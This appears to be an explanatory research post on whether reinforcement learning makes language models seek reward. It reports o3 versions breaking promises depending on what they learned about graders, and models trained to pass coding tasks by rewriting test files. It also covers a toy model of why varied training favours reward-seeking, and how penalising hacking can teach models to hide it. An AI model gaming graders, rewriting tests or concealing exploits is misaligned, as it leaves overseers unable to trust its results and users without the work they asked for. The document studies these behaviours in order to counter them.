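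After seeing documents about a grader that rewarded completion, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. It had done so at about that rate before it saw any documents, so learning about this grader did not make it more dishonest. Documents about a grader that rewarded honesty had a much larger effect, reducing the rate to 9%. The late version could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

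One objection is that the documents primed the models, since they described situations much like the promise task. Because all the documents discussed honesty, priming may explain why both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before. It doesn't so easily explain why the same documents affected the early and late versions so differently.

Later versions might also remember the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations for the coding-style results and found that none accounted for the change. But all the o3 evidence comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. The versions studied also lacked safety training, so the results may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

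### Models trained to cheat

The o3 results concern reinforcement learning in general. To test reward hacking more directly, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, had learned to pass by rewriting the test files.

The table shows the gap in the grader's favor for comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, before and after that training.

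| Model | Average over three authorities, before | After | Against users only, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points | 29 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points | 0 points | 7 points |

The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the increase suggests the models had learned something broader than that one exploit. Kimi changed much less than gpt-oss, which fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less strongly. On the promise task, Kimi's gaps in coding style were smaller or negative, but the estimates were very uncertain.

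This is still a fairly narrow change, because the experiment measured Python style on coding tasks, not honesty or harm. Redwood produced these models to study reward hacking, so they can show what extensive hacking does to a model, but not how often ordinary training would produce the same effect.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect.

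That could reflect a real difference between the models or a failure of the method. Helff and colleagues found that two Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards never gave answers that merely listed trains by name, so Olmo may have had less practice at exploiting checks. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either explanation. Either way, it is too early to treat reward-seeking as a normal result of training on pass/fail checks.

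### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Højmark and colleagues note that tracking the grader's preferences scores well across many environments. A shortcut, by contrast, may work on only one type of task.

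In a simplified example, a run has 1,000 updates, and each update multiplies the odds of every strategy that works on the current task by 1.01. Each type of task has its own shortcut, which starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, but reward-seeking works on every type.

With only one type of task, both strategies benefit from all 1,000 updates, and the shortcut remains 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. With 100 types, each shortcut benefits from only 10 updates, so its odds grow by about 10%. Reward-seeking still benefits from all 1,000, so its odds grow about 21,000-fold, which makes it about 19 times as likely as any one shortcut. Real training would favor reward-seeking less at first, because a rare strategy seldom appears in the attempts and so gets little reinforcement.

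In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out less likely and still dominate after training if the tasks were varied enough. The boundary between cases where it dominated and cases where it didn't was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the task variety needed by roughly the same factor.

However, doing what the user wants also works across many tasks, so varied training should favor that strategy too if every check were accurate. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage only where an artifact can pass without doing the task, or where a correct artifact fails. The argument therefore depends on how many checks are faulty as well as how varied the tasks are.

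Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that could get the best possible score in training, with no special advantage over the others. The paper also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Comparing the remedies

Developers can remove tasks whose checks are easy to exploit. This stops training from reinforcing those exploits and removes the main advantage of reward-seeking over honest work. But developers have to find the loopholes first, and models can find them without any hint. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit four environments with deliberate loopholes without being instructed to.

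Accurate checks can't remove reward-seeking that a model has already learned. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will accept passes an accurate check as often as one that aims to help the user, so training doesn't favor either. Removing exploitable tasks therefore probably works best before the model has trained on them much.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, changes the training instructions but not the tasks or rewards. For example, the prompt for the duration task could state that any way of passing the tests is acceptable. A generator that writes a program to rewrite the tests would then be following its instructions. Without that statement, training would reward the generator for ignoring what the developer wanted. Redwood Research argues that inoculation prompting can let a model with good motives score nearly as well as one that seeks reward.

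This is the opposite of the instructions in Countdown-Code, where Khalifa and colleagues told models not to change the tests. A prohibition can reduce cheating, but if a model cheats anyway and passes, training rewards it for disobeying. Permitting the exploit avoids that, but the exploit still earns the same reward, so the generator may still learn it. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and cite evidence that models trained with it can still generalize in undesirable ways.

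Developers can also try to correct a model's behavior with later alignment training. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for beneficial traits, improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure and extended beyond the areas used in training, so good behavior can generalize as well.

A model that already seeks reward may respond differently to alignment training, because it could learn what graders reward in the training scenarios and keep seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Such a model could also score well on alignment benchmarks for the same reason it scored well in training. Penalizing visible signs of hacking can also teach a model to hide the hacking instead of stopping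 it.

Removing exploitable tasks seems the best first step, since it gives the model fewer chances to learn reward hacking and makes the reward more accurate. Inoculation prompting may help with any remaining loopholes. Later alignment training is still useful, but the o3 results are a reason to test whether a model's good behavior persists when it believes its grader rewards something different.
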